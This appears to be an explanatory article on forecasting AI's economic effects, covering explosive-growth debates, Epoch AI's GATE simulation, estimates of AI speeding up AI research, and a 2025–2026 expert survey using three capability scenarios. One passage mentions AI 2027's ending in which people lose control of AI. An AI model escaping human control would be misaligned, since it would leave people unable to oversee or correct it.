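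Some experiments take a fixed amount of time. Diseases progress and crops grow at their own pace, and engineers learn from a rocket only after building and launching it. If a drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials, instant thinking would shorten the process from ten years to eight. Besiroglu replies that engineers with a thousand times the research effort could launch a hundred different rockets at once instead of one a year. They could also design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. These methods would help most where researchers can list the promising options in advance, and much less with questions such as whether a treatment is still safe after eight years. Clancy finds these replies speculative, and there is little evidence either way.

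People may also prefer that humans do some kinds of work. Chess programs have long beaten every human player, but audiences still watch human tournaments. Clancy adds live concerts and teaching as examples, and expects voters to keep people in charge of politics and the courts. The models treat such work as another set of tasks that machines can't take over. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that it makes up 5 to 10% of the economy and that consumers can substitute other things for it fairly easily, which would allow output to rise more than a thousandfold. Even their pessimistic case, the eightfold rise mentioned above, would count as explosive growth if it happened within eight years, though not if it took twenty. The same calculation applies if firms keep people in charge of important decisions because they don't trust AI to follow instructions.

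Regulation could stop explosive growth even if no technical obstacle does. Governments already require licences for doctors, trials for drugs and planning permission for buildings, and they may restrict AI directly. Besiroglu points out that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year, so a system that costs $100 million to train would cost about $10,000 ten years later. Rules that governments can enforce while only a few companies can afford such a system would then require surveillance on a huge scale. He and Erdil also cite England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers defeated between the 1780s and the 1840s. But England was trying to keep its technology from foreigners while using it at home. Limiting what a country's own hospitals or building firms may do is easier, and regulators have held back nuclear power for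 decades.

Davidson replies that a single country without such rules might be enough. Its growth would take a while to show in world output. If a country with 5% of the world economy grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would take almost 13 years to produce half of world output.

### What the probabilities refer to

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", rather than any one of these obstacles alone, to prevent explosive growth. Materials would be scarce in one sector, data in another and permits in a third. AI may bring very fast progress in sectors without bottlenecks, but those sectors would then shrink as a share of spending, as Baumol described. Besiroglu thinks bottlenecks would mostly delay explosive growth, because the more a task holds up everything else, the more reason investors have to automate it. He expects output to surge once the last bottlenecks are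 removed. Clancy argues that this incentive has existed for a century, during which spending on research rose enormously and growth did not.

Clancy also doubts that anyone can learn much by extending economic models so far beyond the conditions they were built for. Besiroglu accepts the uncertainty but thinks it should make both sides less confident, because growth has accelerated before and several different models imply that it could again. Clancy's point is a good reason to distrust a precise growth rate but a weaker reason to think acceleration is unlikely, since a model that fails far from ordinary conditions can underestimate growth as well as overestimate it.

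Their probabilities and those of the other authors refer to different events and rest on different assumptions.

| Source | Event | Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | World growth above 30% a year by 2100 | None | About 30% |
| Davidson | The same | AI that can replace human workers | Over one third |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | The same | AI that can do most or all tasks, this century | About even |
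| Besiroglu, in the debate | Growth of about 20% a year or more for at least ten years | AI that can do most or all tasks | 65%, later 25 to 75% |
| Clancy, in the debate | The same | The same | 10 to 20% |

Erdil and Besiroglu describe Davidson's 30% chance of explosive growth as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, but in his report it is an overall probability. He also gives a cautious minimum of a little over 10%, which multiplies a chance of over 30% that such AI arrives in time by a chance of over one third that explosive growth follows. An overall 30% requires higher values, such as 60% and 50%.

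In their introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds that both widespread automation and explosive growth will happen by 2100. In their conclusion, they give even odds of explosive growth if AI can do nearly all work. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, their shorter summary, puts the odds at "perhaps slightly better than even". The introduction and conclusion can both be right only if AI that can do nearly all work is almost certain to arrive, and the pair's arguments support the conditional estimate in the conclusion. In the debate, Besiroglu gives an 80% chance of such AI this century, which would make the overall probability of explosive growth about 40%.

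Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth even odds, although they rate each of nine objections as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. These judgements are compatible, because if each objection had a 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, independently of the others, the chance that none of them did would be only 39%. They think the chance is higher than this calculation suggests, because the objections tend to be right or wrong together. If AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will get around many bottlenecks at once.

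Faster progress in AI since these authors wrote should raise the overall probabilities, since it makes the necessary systems more likely to arrive before 2100. It affects the conditional probabilities much less, because they already assume those systems exist. If Clancy accepted Besiroglu's 80% probability that the systems arrive, his overall probability would be 8 to 16%, compared with Besiroglu's original estimate of 52%.

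## Simulating computing power, investment and automation together

The growth models in the last section show what happens once AI can do nearly all work, but most of them don't show when that will be. A simulation estimates the dates by starting from the present stock of chips, machines and workers, calculating next year's stock from this year's, and repeating the step for decades. This requires choosing a value for every parameter, including several that nobody has measured.

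### How GATE works

Epoch AI's simulation, *GATE*, runs in a web browser, where anyone can change its inputs. An imaginary planner divides each year's world output between consumption, AI chips, research on chips, research on software, and ordinary machines and buildings. The planner tries to make everyone's consumption as valuable as possible over the whole future, giving later years less weight. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much computing power full automation will take.

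In the first step of the loop, investment buys computing power. A dollar's worth of chips initially performs about 10^18 operations a year, and better software achieves more with each operation. "Effective compute" is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the software. New software improves every chip already in use, while new hardware designs improve only the chips bought afterwards. About 30% of the stock wears out each year. Chips cost more when the stock grows quickly. At the default settings, the model's cost equation implies that doubling the world's stock within a year costs ten times the chips' normal price, and tripling it costs 39 times.

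In the second step, computing power automates tasks. Nothing changes until the largest training run passes a threshold, after which every tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks:

share automated = initial share + (1 − initial share) × (tenfold increases since the threshold ÷ tenfold increases from the threshold to full automation)

If the initial share is close to zero and full automation is six tenfold increases beyond the threshold, AI can do half of all tasks after three tenfold increases. The planner also needs computing power to run the trained systems, and the amount available for each task determines how many "digital workers" do it. Running a system for longer can make up for less training, but only within limits.

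Digital workers then raise output, and the planner invests part of the increase in more chips and research, which starts the loop again.

| Input | Default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| World output at the start | $110 trillion | $105 to 115 trillion |
| Yearly spending on AI chips at the start | $200 billion | $50 to 800 billion |
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10^25 effective operations | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
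| Most that hardware can still improve, per dollar | 100,000-fold | 1,000-fold to 10 million-fold, from the default start |
| Most that software can still improve | 10,000-fold | 50-fold to 100 million-fold |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | About 0.6 | About 0.17 to 0.83 |

### The default results

With these settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, and growth reaches 30% a year by 2035. Three months after the model's release, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, called the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. Both had helped build the model, and they said they had designed it for qualitative insight, not precise prediction. Erdil, in the remark that Cunningham quotes, also cites uncertainty about the model as a reason not to expect 30% growth so soon.

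The investment figure is stranger, because the planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, which is 24% of world output and about 125 times the initial yearly spending on chips in the table. Potlogea and Ho explain that the world's workers earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so a planner who is certain that AI will eventually do their work would give up a great deal to have it sooner. Much of the money would go to the extra cost of expanding quickly. If the world's AI chips were worth $400 billion and the planner spent the whole $25 trillion on adding to them, the model's cost equation implies that this would buy only about $750 billion worth of chips at normal prices.

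Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap between this figure and actual investment. AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, but allowing for this barely changed the 2025 figure. When they also made investors unsure whether AI would ever automate more than 30% of tasks, the model's investment fell to about 15% of world output, still far above anything observed. They suggest other causes, such as fear of regulation or heavy taxes, but say they can't identify the main one. They conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, but a gap this large is also evidence that one or more of the model's inputs are wrong. Share prices and interest rates show more directly what investors expect.

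### Growth when AI can do 30% or 40% of tasks

Epoch has published two growth figures that come from different simulation runs. In the default run, growth exceeds 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. In the other, growth is only 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. That run adds three obstacles: developers undervalue research by a factor of ten, investors see an even chance that automation will stop at 30%, and people whose tasks disappear never move to other work. Cunningham lists the two figures one after the other, which makes it look as if more automation meant slower growth.

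The share of tasks that AI automates also can't determine a growth rate by itself, because growth depends on how quickly that share rises. With the default elasticity, unlimited AI labour in 30% of tasks would multiply the economy's total labour input by about 2.5 if displaced workers moved to other tasks, or by 1.7 if they did not. If capital kept pace, output would rise by the same factor. Output would then grow by 20% a year with that movement of workers or 12% without it if the change took five years, and by less than 5% or less than 3% if it took twenty. The assumed speed of automation therefore accounts for most of the difference between a boom and a decade of ordinary good growth.

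Even with all three obstacles, growth passes 30% at about the point where AI can do every task. Potlogea and Ho say this ease of acceleration was one of the two things that most changed their views, along with the case for much larger AI investment. They had expected slow tasks and other frictions to hold growth back more, and now think explosive growth could happen in a wider range of cases. They still think it is overconfident to be nearly certain either way, for example by putting the chance of 30% growth this century below 1% or above 99%. They were also reluctant to keep adding obstacles until the output looked reasonable, because a model adjusted to match their expectations can't be evidence for those expectations.

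*GATE* leaves out important forces that could slow or speed up growth. It has no regulation or shortage of training data, and it doesn't model robots separately. Including these could slow automation. It also keeps technology outside AI fixed, so AI never speeds up research on medicines or materials. Faster research of this kind is one of the main reasons growth theorists expect growth to accelerate. In many cases, adding it to the model would send consumption to infinity, and the method for calculating the planner's choices would stop working.

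### AI that speeds up AI research

GATE also doesn't distinguish between AI research done by people and by AI systems. In the model, software improves when the planner spends money on it. Some AI researchers expect a much faster process in which AI improves its own software without waiting for new chips or a larger economy. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when such a process could sustain itself.

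People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, says that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback that needs no human help or makes progress faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues instead define a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if companies add no more researchers or chips. Fully automating research does not guarantee this, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

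Their basic condition concerns algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable system:

(effect of efficiency on further progress) + (effect of AI capability on further progress × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In most industries the first term alone is well below 1. The second term is the new loop, in which better algorithms make better AI, which then finds better algorithms. To use published data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product:

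return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the first factor at about 1, since efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research staff and chips for experiments have also tripled. For the last factor, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many tests. A 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, tripling efficiency would add seven points, which would roughly triple research effort, enough to triple efficiency again.

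They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported working four times as fast with Claude, which is about 9% compounded over 16 points. The product is then about 0.56, too low for a self-sustaining acceleration.

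A feedback loop of this strength could still more than double the progress that companies get from adding people and chips, although progress would not keep accelerating without those additions. If the product stayed at 0.56, each round of improvement would lead to another 56% as large, and all the rounds together would add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the first.

### The developers' own measurements

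The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff about Claude Mythos Preview, which the company published in April 2026. It is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. Technical workers more generally reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey by METR. Even an accurate figure would overstate the gain in research, because researchers also need chips for experiments, and writing code faster doesn't give them more chips. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

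AI developers published other figures in 2026, all from internal data. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

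These figures are good evidence that developers now use AI heavily in research, but much weaker evidence about the loop. Lines of code don't measure discoveries, and the hundredfold increase is in computing power, which is an input to research. If the extra computing power didn't speed up progress, the estimated return to research would fall.

### How firm is the 9%?

The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on inputs that could easily be wrong. The table changes one assumption at a time.

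| Assumption | Product (above 1 sustains itself) |
|---|---|
| Fourfold gain over 16 points; efficiency and research inputs both triple each year | 0.56 |
| Twofold gain over the 16 points | 0.28 |
| Research inputs grow tenfold each year | 0.27 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold each year | 1.18 |
| Gain of 1.5 times over the first 10 points, then up to fourfold over the last 6 | 1.06 |

Two of these changes reverse the conclusion. The tenfold figure for efficiency is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that Cunningham and colleagues cite but don't use in their main calculation. The last row is hypothetical, but it shows how an average over 16 points can hide a recent acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. The two METR researchers who wrote the METR note, and who also co-wrote the paper, call its calibration "very loose" and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

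The loop could also weaken after a strong start. If AI improves only some parts of an algorithm, the other parts take up a growing share of the computation. For example, if the steps AI can improve use half of the computation, reducing their share to zero would only double efficiency. Progress may also be limited by the computing power needed for experiments. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, so a company with many more AI researchers might soon run short of chips to test their ideas.

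Faster AI research might also have little effect on the economy for some time. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is most likely to speed up first in work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But their calculation leaves out the money that better AI brings in, which companies can spend on more chips. GATE includes that feedback loop for the whole economy but omits the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A forecast that combined both loops would need several more elasticities that nobody has measured well.

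### Auditing a simulation

The simplest check is to change one input and see whether it affects the date of full automation or the size of the effect. In GATE, the date depends mostly on how much computing power full automation requires. Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 operations, about ten billion (10^10) times the largest training run at the start of 2025. If effective compute for training grows tenfold a year, somewhat slower than its recent pace, AI reaches that level in 2035. If the requirement is a thousand times lower, the date is 2032. If the requirement stays at 10^36 but effective compute only triples each year, the date is 2046.

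The level of compute at which automation begins mainly affects how sudden the change is. If compute grows tenfold each year and full automation arrives in 2035, automation that begins at one hundred-millionth of the compute needed for full automation would take eight years. If it begins at one ten-thousandth, the same change would take four years, and economic growth would peak much higher.

The elasticity mainly affects the size of the gain while people still do some of the work. If AI labour became unlimited in 30% of tasks and displaced workers moved to the others, total labour input would be multiplied by 1.5 at the lowest elasticity GATE permits, 2.5 at the default and 8.5 at the highest. The elasticity matters much less once AI can do everything. Readers who doubt the date of GATE's boom therefore have more reason to question the computing requirement than the elasticity, which matters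 more for the gains from partial automation.

An audit should also cover the documentation. *GATE* gives the ceiling on software improvement as 10,000-fold in a table and 100,000-fold in the explanation. Its appendix still contains a drafting note about explaining how the solver avoids settling on a plan that is only better than similar plans. Both are reasons to rerun the model before relying on a particular year from its results, though neither shows that the results are wrong.

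It is harder to say what would count against such a model. Its default run was already wrong about investment in 2025, and it will be wrong again if world growth in 2027 is ordinary. But a user could raise the computing requirement a thousandfold, which would delay the boom too long for current data to test it. To make the model testable, forecasters would have to write down the requirement and the threshold in advance, then enter actual investment instead of the planner's ideal. If effective compute passed their threshold and rose another hundredfold, but AI could do hardly any more paid tasks than before, their version of the automation equation would be wrong.

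The best test of the research loop would give researchers better AI while holding staff and chips fixed, but companies keep adding both. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure how much productivity rises when AI becomes more capable. They also ask companies to publish the computing power used for models trained since 2024 and how they divide their research spending. If several generations of models each raised the output of whole research projects by only 2 or 3% per point, a self-sustaining acceleration would be unlikely soon. Gains that stayed above 15% per point would make it likely, if the estimates of the other two factors were right.

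## Making forecasts within scenarios

Growth models and *GATE* calculate AI's effect on the economy from equations. People can also estimate it by judgement, making a conditional forecast for each of several scenarios and an unconditional forecast that accounts for every scenario and its probability. Anyone who makes both has to separate what they think AI will be able to do from how they think those abilities will affect the economy. They can also allow for things the models leave out, such as regulation, wars and an ageing population.

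Forecasts of this kind were rare until recently. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, knew of only two concrete economic forecasts for AI that can do everything people do. Both came from models, one by Korinek and Suh and the other called *GATE*.

### Writing the scenarios

The organiser first describes a few levels of AI capability that the world might reach by some date. Each forecaster gives every level a probability, then assumes each in turn and forecasts growth, employment or whatever else is of interest. Finally, the forecaster estimates the same outcomes with no assumption about AI, and the organiser checks that the numbers fit together:

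unconditional forecast = sum over all scenarios of (probability of the scenario × forecast within it)

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a scenario with 6% growth and an 80% chance to one with 2%. Their unconditional forecast should be 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8%. But this calculation is exact only for averages, and most surveys ask for medians. This person's median could reasonably be only a little above 2%, because there is an 80% chance that growth would be close to 2%. Checking forecasts this way is therefore better for catching large errors, such as an unconditional forecast higher than the forecast in every scenario.

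Using more scenarios describes the future in more detail, but respondents need more time to answer. With 15 outcomes, two dates, and three scenarios plus the unconditional case, a respondent may have to provide up to 120 medians, and a fourth scenario would add 30 more. With only two scenarios, each would cover such different kinds of AI that a forecast within it would mean little.

The scenarios also have to cover every case without overlapping, or the probabilities will not add up to one. Real AI progress will not match any description exactly, so organisers can ask forecasters which scenario will be the closest match. The most advanced scenario then includes everything beyond its description, up to AI far more capable than people. A forecaster who pictures only the description will leave out the most extreme cases, which may matter most for growth.

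Scenarios that describe what AI can do, rather than how widely people use it, let forecasters judge adoption themselves. If AI did half of all office work in a scenario, most of the economic question would already be settled. A scenario about capability still has to include the AI's running cost, because that affects how many firms would use it.

### Single narratives and workshops

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells one detailed story instead. AI agents take over more and more AI research at a leading American company, progress accelerates during 2027, and the story splits into two endings, one in which people lose control and one in which they slow down. Writing a narrative like this requires working out what happens each month and who would respond to whom. Readers can also compare it with events as they happen.

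AI 2027 cannot provide an estimate of AI's impact, because an exact sequence of events is very unlikely even if each step is plausible. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have only an 11% chance of all happening. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true, even if it makes the story more convincing. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had already moved to 2028 when the story was published, so he did not treat its dates as a central forecast. To turn the story into an estimate, he would need to assign it a probability and forecast AI's impact across all the futures it leaves out.

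Workshops combine features of stories and surveys. At Threshold 2030, a two-day meeting in Boston in October 2024, about 30 economists, AI policy specialists and forecasters considered three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. They imagined daily life and work in each one, drew diagrams of what would raise or lower economic measures, and discussed questions for forecasters. Such meetings are good for finding mechanisms that one person would miss, but less suited to producing numbers, because 30 invited people who talk to each other for two days do not give independent estimates.

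### A survey with three scenarios

Karger and colleagues used the full procedure in their survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked only about the United States. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

They drew the economists from authors in the field, conference speakers and leading departments. They chose the AI industry group at random from research and engineering staff at companies that develop or apply the most advanced models. They invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) finished the survey and 121 met the criteria. The completion rate among superforecasters was 70%. The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, superforecasters $60 an hour, and members of the public $30 or $40 in total. The best written explanations also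 won prizes.

With so few experts responding, the sample may differ from the profession in ways that can't be detected. Karger and colleagues call the participants "leading economists" in their summary, but only two came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. The participants were also younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for experience and region, but this changed the results little. They could not correct for any difference in beliefs between economists willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts and the rest of the profession.

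Each scenario combined several abilities, and an ability counted only if AI could match people's present cost and reliability. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for AI at the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; literature reviews like a good PhD student's; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
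| Moderate | Nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving anywhere people can; rapid advances in solar cells from automated laboratories | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | Better than every freelance software engineer and paralegal; years of research in months or days; robots that can assist in any home or factory | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. The economists disagreed with each other much more than the two groups disagreed. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

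Karger and colleagues checked that each person's probabilities added up to one and that their conditional forecasts were consistent with their unconditional ones. They asked people to revise answers that failed a check, and removed some of the forecasts that stayed inconsistent. These corrections barely changed the group results, so they do not explain the survey's modest growth figures.

### The forecasts

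The figures below are each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, averaged over five years. The range in the last column runs from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid | Range for the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
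| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

No group's median is close to 30%, even in a world where AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks two decades earlier. On the economists' figures, US GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast.

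Official forecasters expect growth to slow as the population ages. The two long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison are 1.3% and 1.6% for the late 2040s. The economists' overall forecast of 2.5%, which is close to the present rate, is about a percentage point higher, and AI is the obvious candidate to explain the difference.

The economists expect larger changes in work and wealth. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults who work or look for work falls from about 62% to 55% by 2050, compared with 59.2% in the slow scenario. The 4.2-point gap is about 11 million people at today's population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. The richest tenth of households own 80% of wealth, a share last seen in 1939. Real median household income still rises, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000, so most of the economists do not expect the fall in living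 standards that Korinek and Suh's wage figures would suggest.

These gaps between scenarios partly reflect factors other than AI. AI is more likely to advance rapidly if there is no major war, investors have money and power stations are easy to build, and all of these also help growth directly. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that fast-AI worlds differ from slow-AI worlds in ways besides AI progress. The same problem affects any conditional forecast whose scenarios could have many causes.

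The economists' most common explanation for modest growth was slow adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. Others mentioned shortages of chips and energy, trade wars, ageing and lower immigration. They expect slow adoption even in the rapid scenario, where the median economist forecasts that generative AI will assist with 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. The median superforecaster forecasts only 33% in 2050. This measure would exclude work that AI does with no person involved, but 33% is still low for a technology that could do most jobs as cheaply and reliably as people.

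The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts gave different reasons. They expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh every obstacle. Some doubted that US GDP would still mean much in such a world, or that the United States would still exist.

Forecasters also had to guess how governments would respond to each scenario. When Karger and colleagues asked about six policies separately, the median economist thought retraining credits would add 0.2 percentage points to growth in the rapid scenario. They expected a basic income of $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% sales tax, to leave growth unchanged and reduce workforce participation by two percentage points. These effects are small compared with the economists' range of 1.0 to 7.0% for growth, so the choice among these policies can explain little of their uncertainty.

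### Weighting the scenarios

The economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting them by the average probabilities gives:

(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.6) + (0.140 × 3.3) = 2.47%

This is very close to the 2.5% the economists forecast directly, so the group's overall forecast follows from its views about each scenario. Readers who disagree with one input can replace it. The match does not prove that each economist was consistent, because the calculation combines average probabilities with median growth rates from the whole group.

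Changing the probabilities of the scenarios has little effect on expected growth. If the chance of rapid progress doubles to 28% and the chances of the other two scenarios shrink in proportion, expected growth rises only to 2.6%. Even someone certain of rapid progress would expect just 3.3%. Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their sample with LEAP, a separate expert panel. LEAP's members gave rapid progress a higher probability in February 2026, but their economic forecasts were hardly different.

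The growth rate within the rapid scenario can matter far more. For 2045–2049, the economists' figures imply growth of about 2.3% outside the rapid scenario, since 0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.34 = 2.5. If growth in the rapid scenario were 30% instead of 3.5%, the average would rise to 6.2%. The median would stay close to 2.5%, because there would still be an 86% chance of ordinary growth. An unconditional median can therefore be close to ordinary growth even if the forecaster sees a serious chance of an enormous change.

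### What the 10% cap hides

Medians of medians also hide disagreement, so Karger and colleagues produced a second set of results by fitting a bell curve to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth, then averaging each group's curves into a pooled distribution. The two methods can give very different results. In the rapid scenario, the median AI expert's 90th percentile for 2025–2029 is 6.5%, but the pooled distribution's is 10%, the survey's upper limit. A minority of AI experts must therefore expect much faster growth than the group's median suggests.

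The pooled curve doesn't show how far above 10% the growth forecasts go, because Karger and colleagues count every value above 10% as exactly 10%. They did this to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the measured spread, and they note that some experts forecast growth well above the cap. Suppose a tenth of a group's probability lies above 10% growth. The cap lowers the group's expected growth by 0.2 percentage points if that part averages 12%, and by two points if it averages 30%, but the capped distribution is the same in both cases.

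Removing the cap would not recover all of the missing information. Someone who gives explosive growth a 5% chance in the rapid scenario and someone who gives it none can report the same three percentiles, since 5% of the probability fits above the 90th percentile. The bell curve then gives explosive growth practically no chance in either case. When fitted to the AI experts' median answers for 2045–2049, it puts growth of 30% about nine standard deviations above the middle. The survey is good evidence that most experts do not expect explosive growth, but it doesn't measure how likely they think it is. A direct question about the chance of growth above 10%, 20% and 30% would have measured this.

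### What the experts disagree about

Cunningham collected growth forecasts and concluded that the disagreement between them was "about the AI, not about the economics". He points out that Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's both in effect assume that AI will get no better, while *GATE* assumes full automation. If Cunningham is right, Acemoglu might also forecast very fast growth if he expected full automation.

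Public arguments rarely settle this, because the people arguing differ about both AI progress and adoption. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* puts Korinek and Narayanan in opposing camps, for example, and they differ about both. Researchers can instead survey people with different expectations about AI and ask them all to assume the same scenario.

Karger and colleagues used the economists' answers to test Cunningham's claim. They imagined drawing a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's distribution, and calculated how much of the total variance comes from each of the three draws. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios here.

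| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists across scenarios, which includes their views of AI progress | 0.3% | 0.3% |

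Most of the variance in growth forecasts arises because each economist is very unsure what growth will be, even within a given scenario. Nearly all of the disagreement between economists is also within scenarios. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists' disagreement about growth comes mainly from different views of AI's economic effects, and hardly at all from different views of its progress.

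This result arises because economists' disagreement about the chance of rapid progress has little effect on their overall growth forecasts. The lower and upper quartiles for that chance are 6.7% and 20%, but rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, so the difference changes the overall forecasts by about 0.13 points. Growth forecasts within the moderate scenario alone vary more, with quartiles of 2.2% and 3.0%, a difference of 0.8 points.

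This result depends on the economists expecting rapid AI to change growth only a little, and it would reverse if they expected a much larger effect. With two scenarios that have probabilities of 14% and 86%, the variance between them is 0.14 × 0.86 × the square of the gap in expected growth. A gap of one percentage point gives 0.12, or about 5% of the total variance of 2.2. A gap of ten points would give 12, and the difference between scenarios would then account for about 85% of the total variance.

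The 16.1% also includes disagreement unrelated to AI. In the slow scenario, where AI changes least, the quartiles are still 1.5% and 2.2%, perhaps because the economists expect different levels of immigration or different trade policies. In the rapid scenario, the quartiles are 2.9% and 4.5%, more than twice as far apart. This increase in spread is better evidence of disagreement about AI's economic effects than the 16.1%.

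Karger and colleagues also had to drop 11 to 21% of economists' answers from each calculation because the fitted distributions contradicted each other. This happens when someone reports a narrow overall range but gives a high probability to a rapid scenario whose range is very wide. If a person gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance and a standard deviation of four points, that scenario alone contributes 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 to the variance, but an overall standard deviation of two points implies a total variance of only 4. The excluded people may therefore include some whose forecasts depend most on whether AI progress is rapid.

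The test is limited because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. The growth figures for "2030" cover 2025 to 2029, but AI may reach the rapid level only at the end of 2030, so a forecast of 3.3% for those years is mostly about the period leading up to highly capable AI. By 2045–2049 such AI would have existed for at least fifteen years, but the scenarios do not specify what happens to AI after 2030. One economist may assume that progress stops there and another that it continues for two decades. If their growth forecasts differ for this reason, the calculation counts a disagreement about AI as one about economics. The slow scenario has the same problem, since slow progress to 2030 is compatible with full automation in 2040.

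Each scenario combines office work with robotics, and Karger and colleagues note that some respondents assumed faster progress in office work and slower progress in robotics than the scenario described. They think this had a limited effect because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same direction. They also suspect that respondents' forecasts stayed too close to the past because the survey displayed historical data prominently.

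Some people may also accept a scenario in words and then forecast for a much weaker kind of AI. In a draft, *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. Once he did, he expected extreme effects. If a specialist can make that mistake, so can a respondent answering many questions in eight hours. Their 3.5% forecast would then reflect doubt about the scenario as much as a view of economics.

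A survey fixed at 2030 therefore can't settle the dispute, but it weakens Cunningham's original claim. The rapid scenario describes robots that can work in any factory and AI researchers that finish years of work in days, both for what a human would cost. Growth models with comparable AI can produce growth of 30%, while the median economist forecasts 3.5%. Different ideas of what AI will be able to do after 2030 probably don't explain all of that gap. Cunningham reports a similar pattern among forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who expect rapid progress in AI but little change in employment and other economic measures.

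Verschuere and Cameron (2026), in *What Economists Are Missing About AI*, offer another explanation for the range of forecasts. They argue that economists estimate growth, jobs and prices separately, and concentrate on what AI can do now instead of how fast it will spread and how much of each job it will eventually reach. Their own model covers all three outcomes and predicts about $2 trillion of extra output in the long run, falling prices and the loss of about 20 million American jobs. The job loss is roughly twice that in Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, while the extra output is less than a fifth of that scenario's $11 trillion, although the two comparisons use different baselines. The article in ProMarket attributes the disagreement to differences in models and assumptions, which is true but does not show whether Karger or Cunningham is right. Forecasters still have to estimate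 how much of a job AI can reach, which depends on its capability, and how fast it will spread, which depends mostly on the economy.

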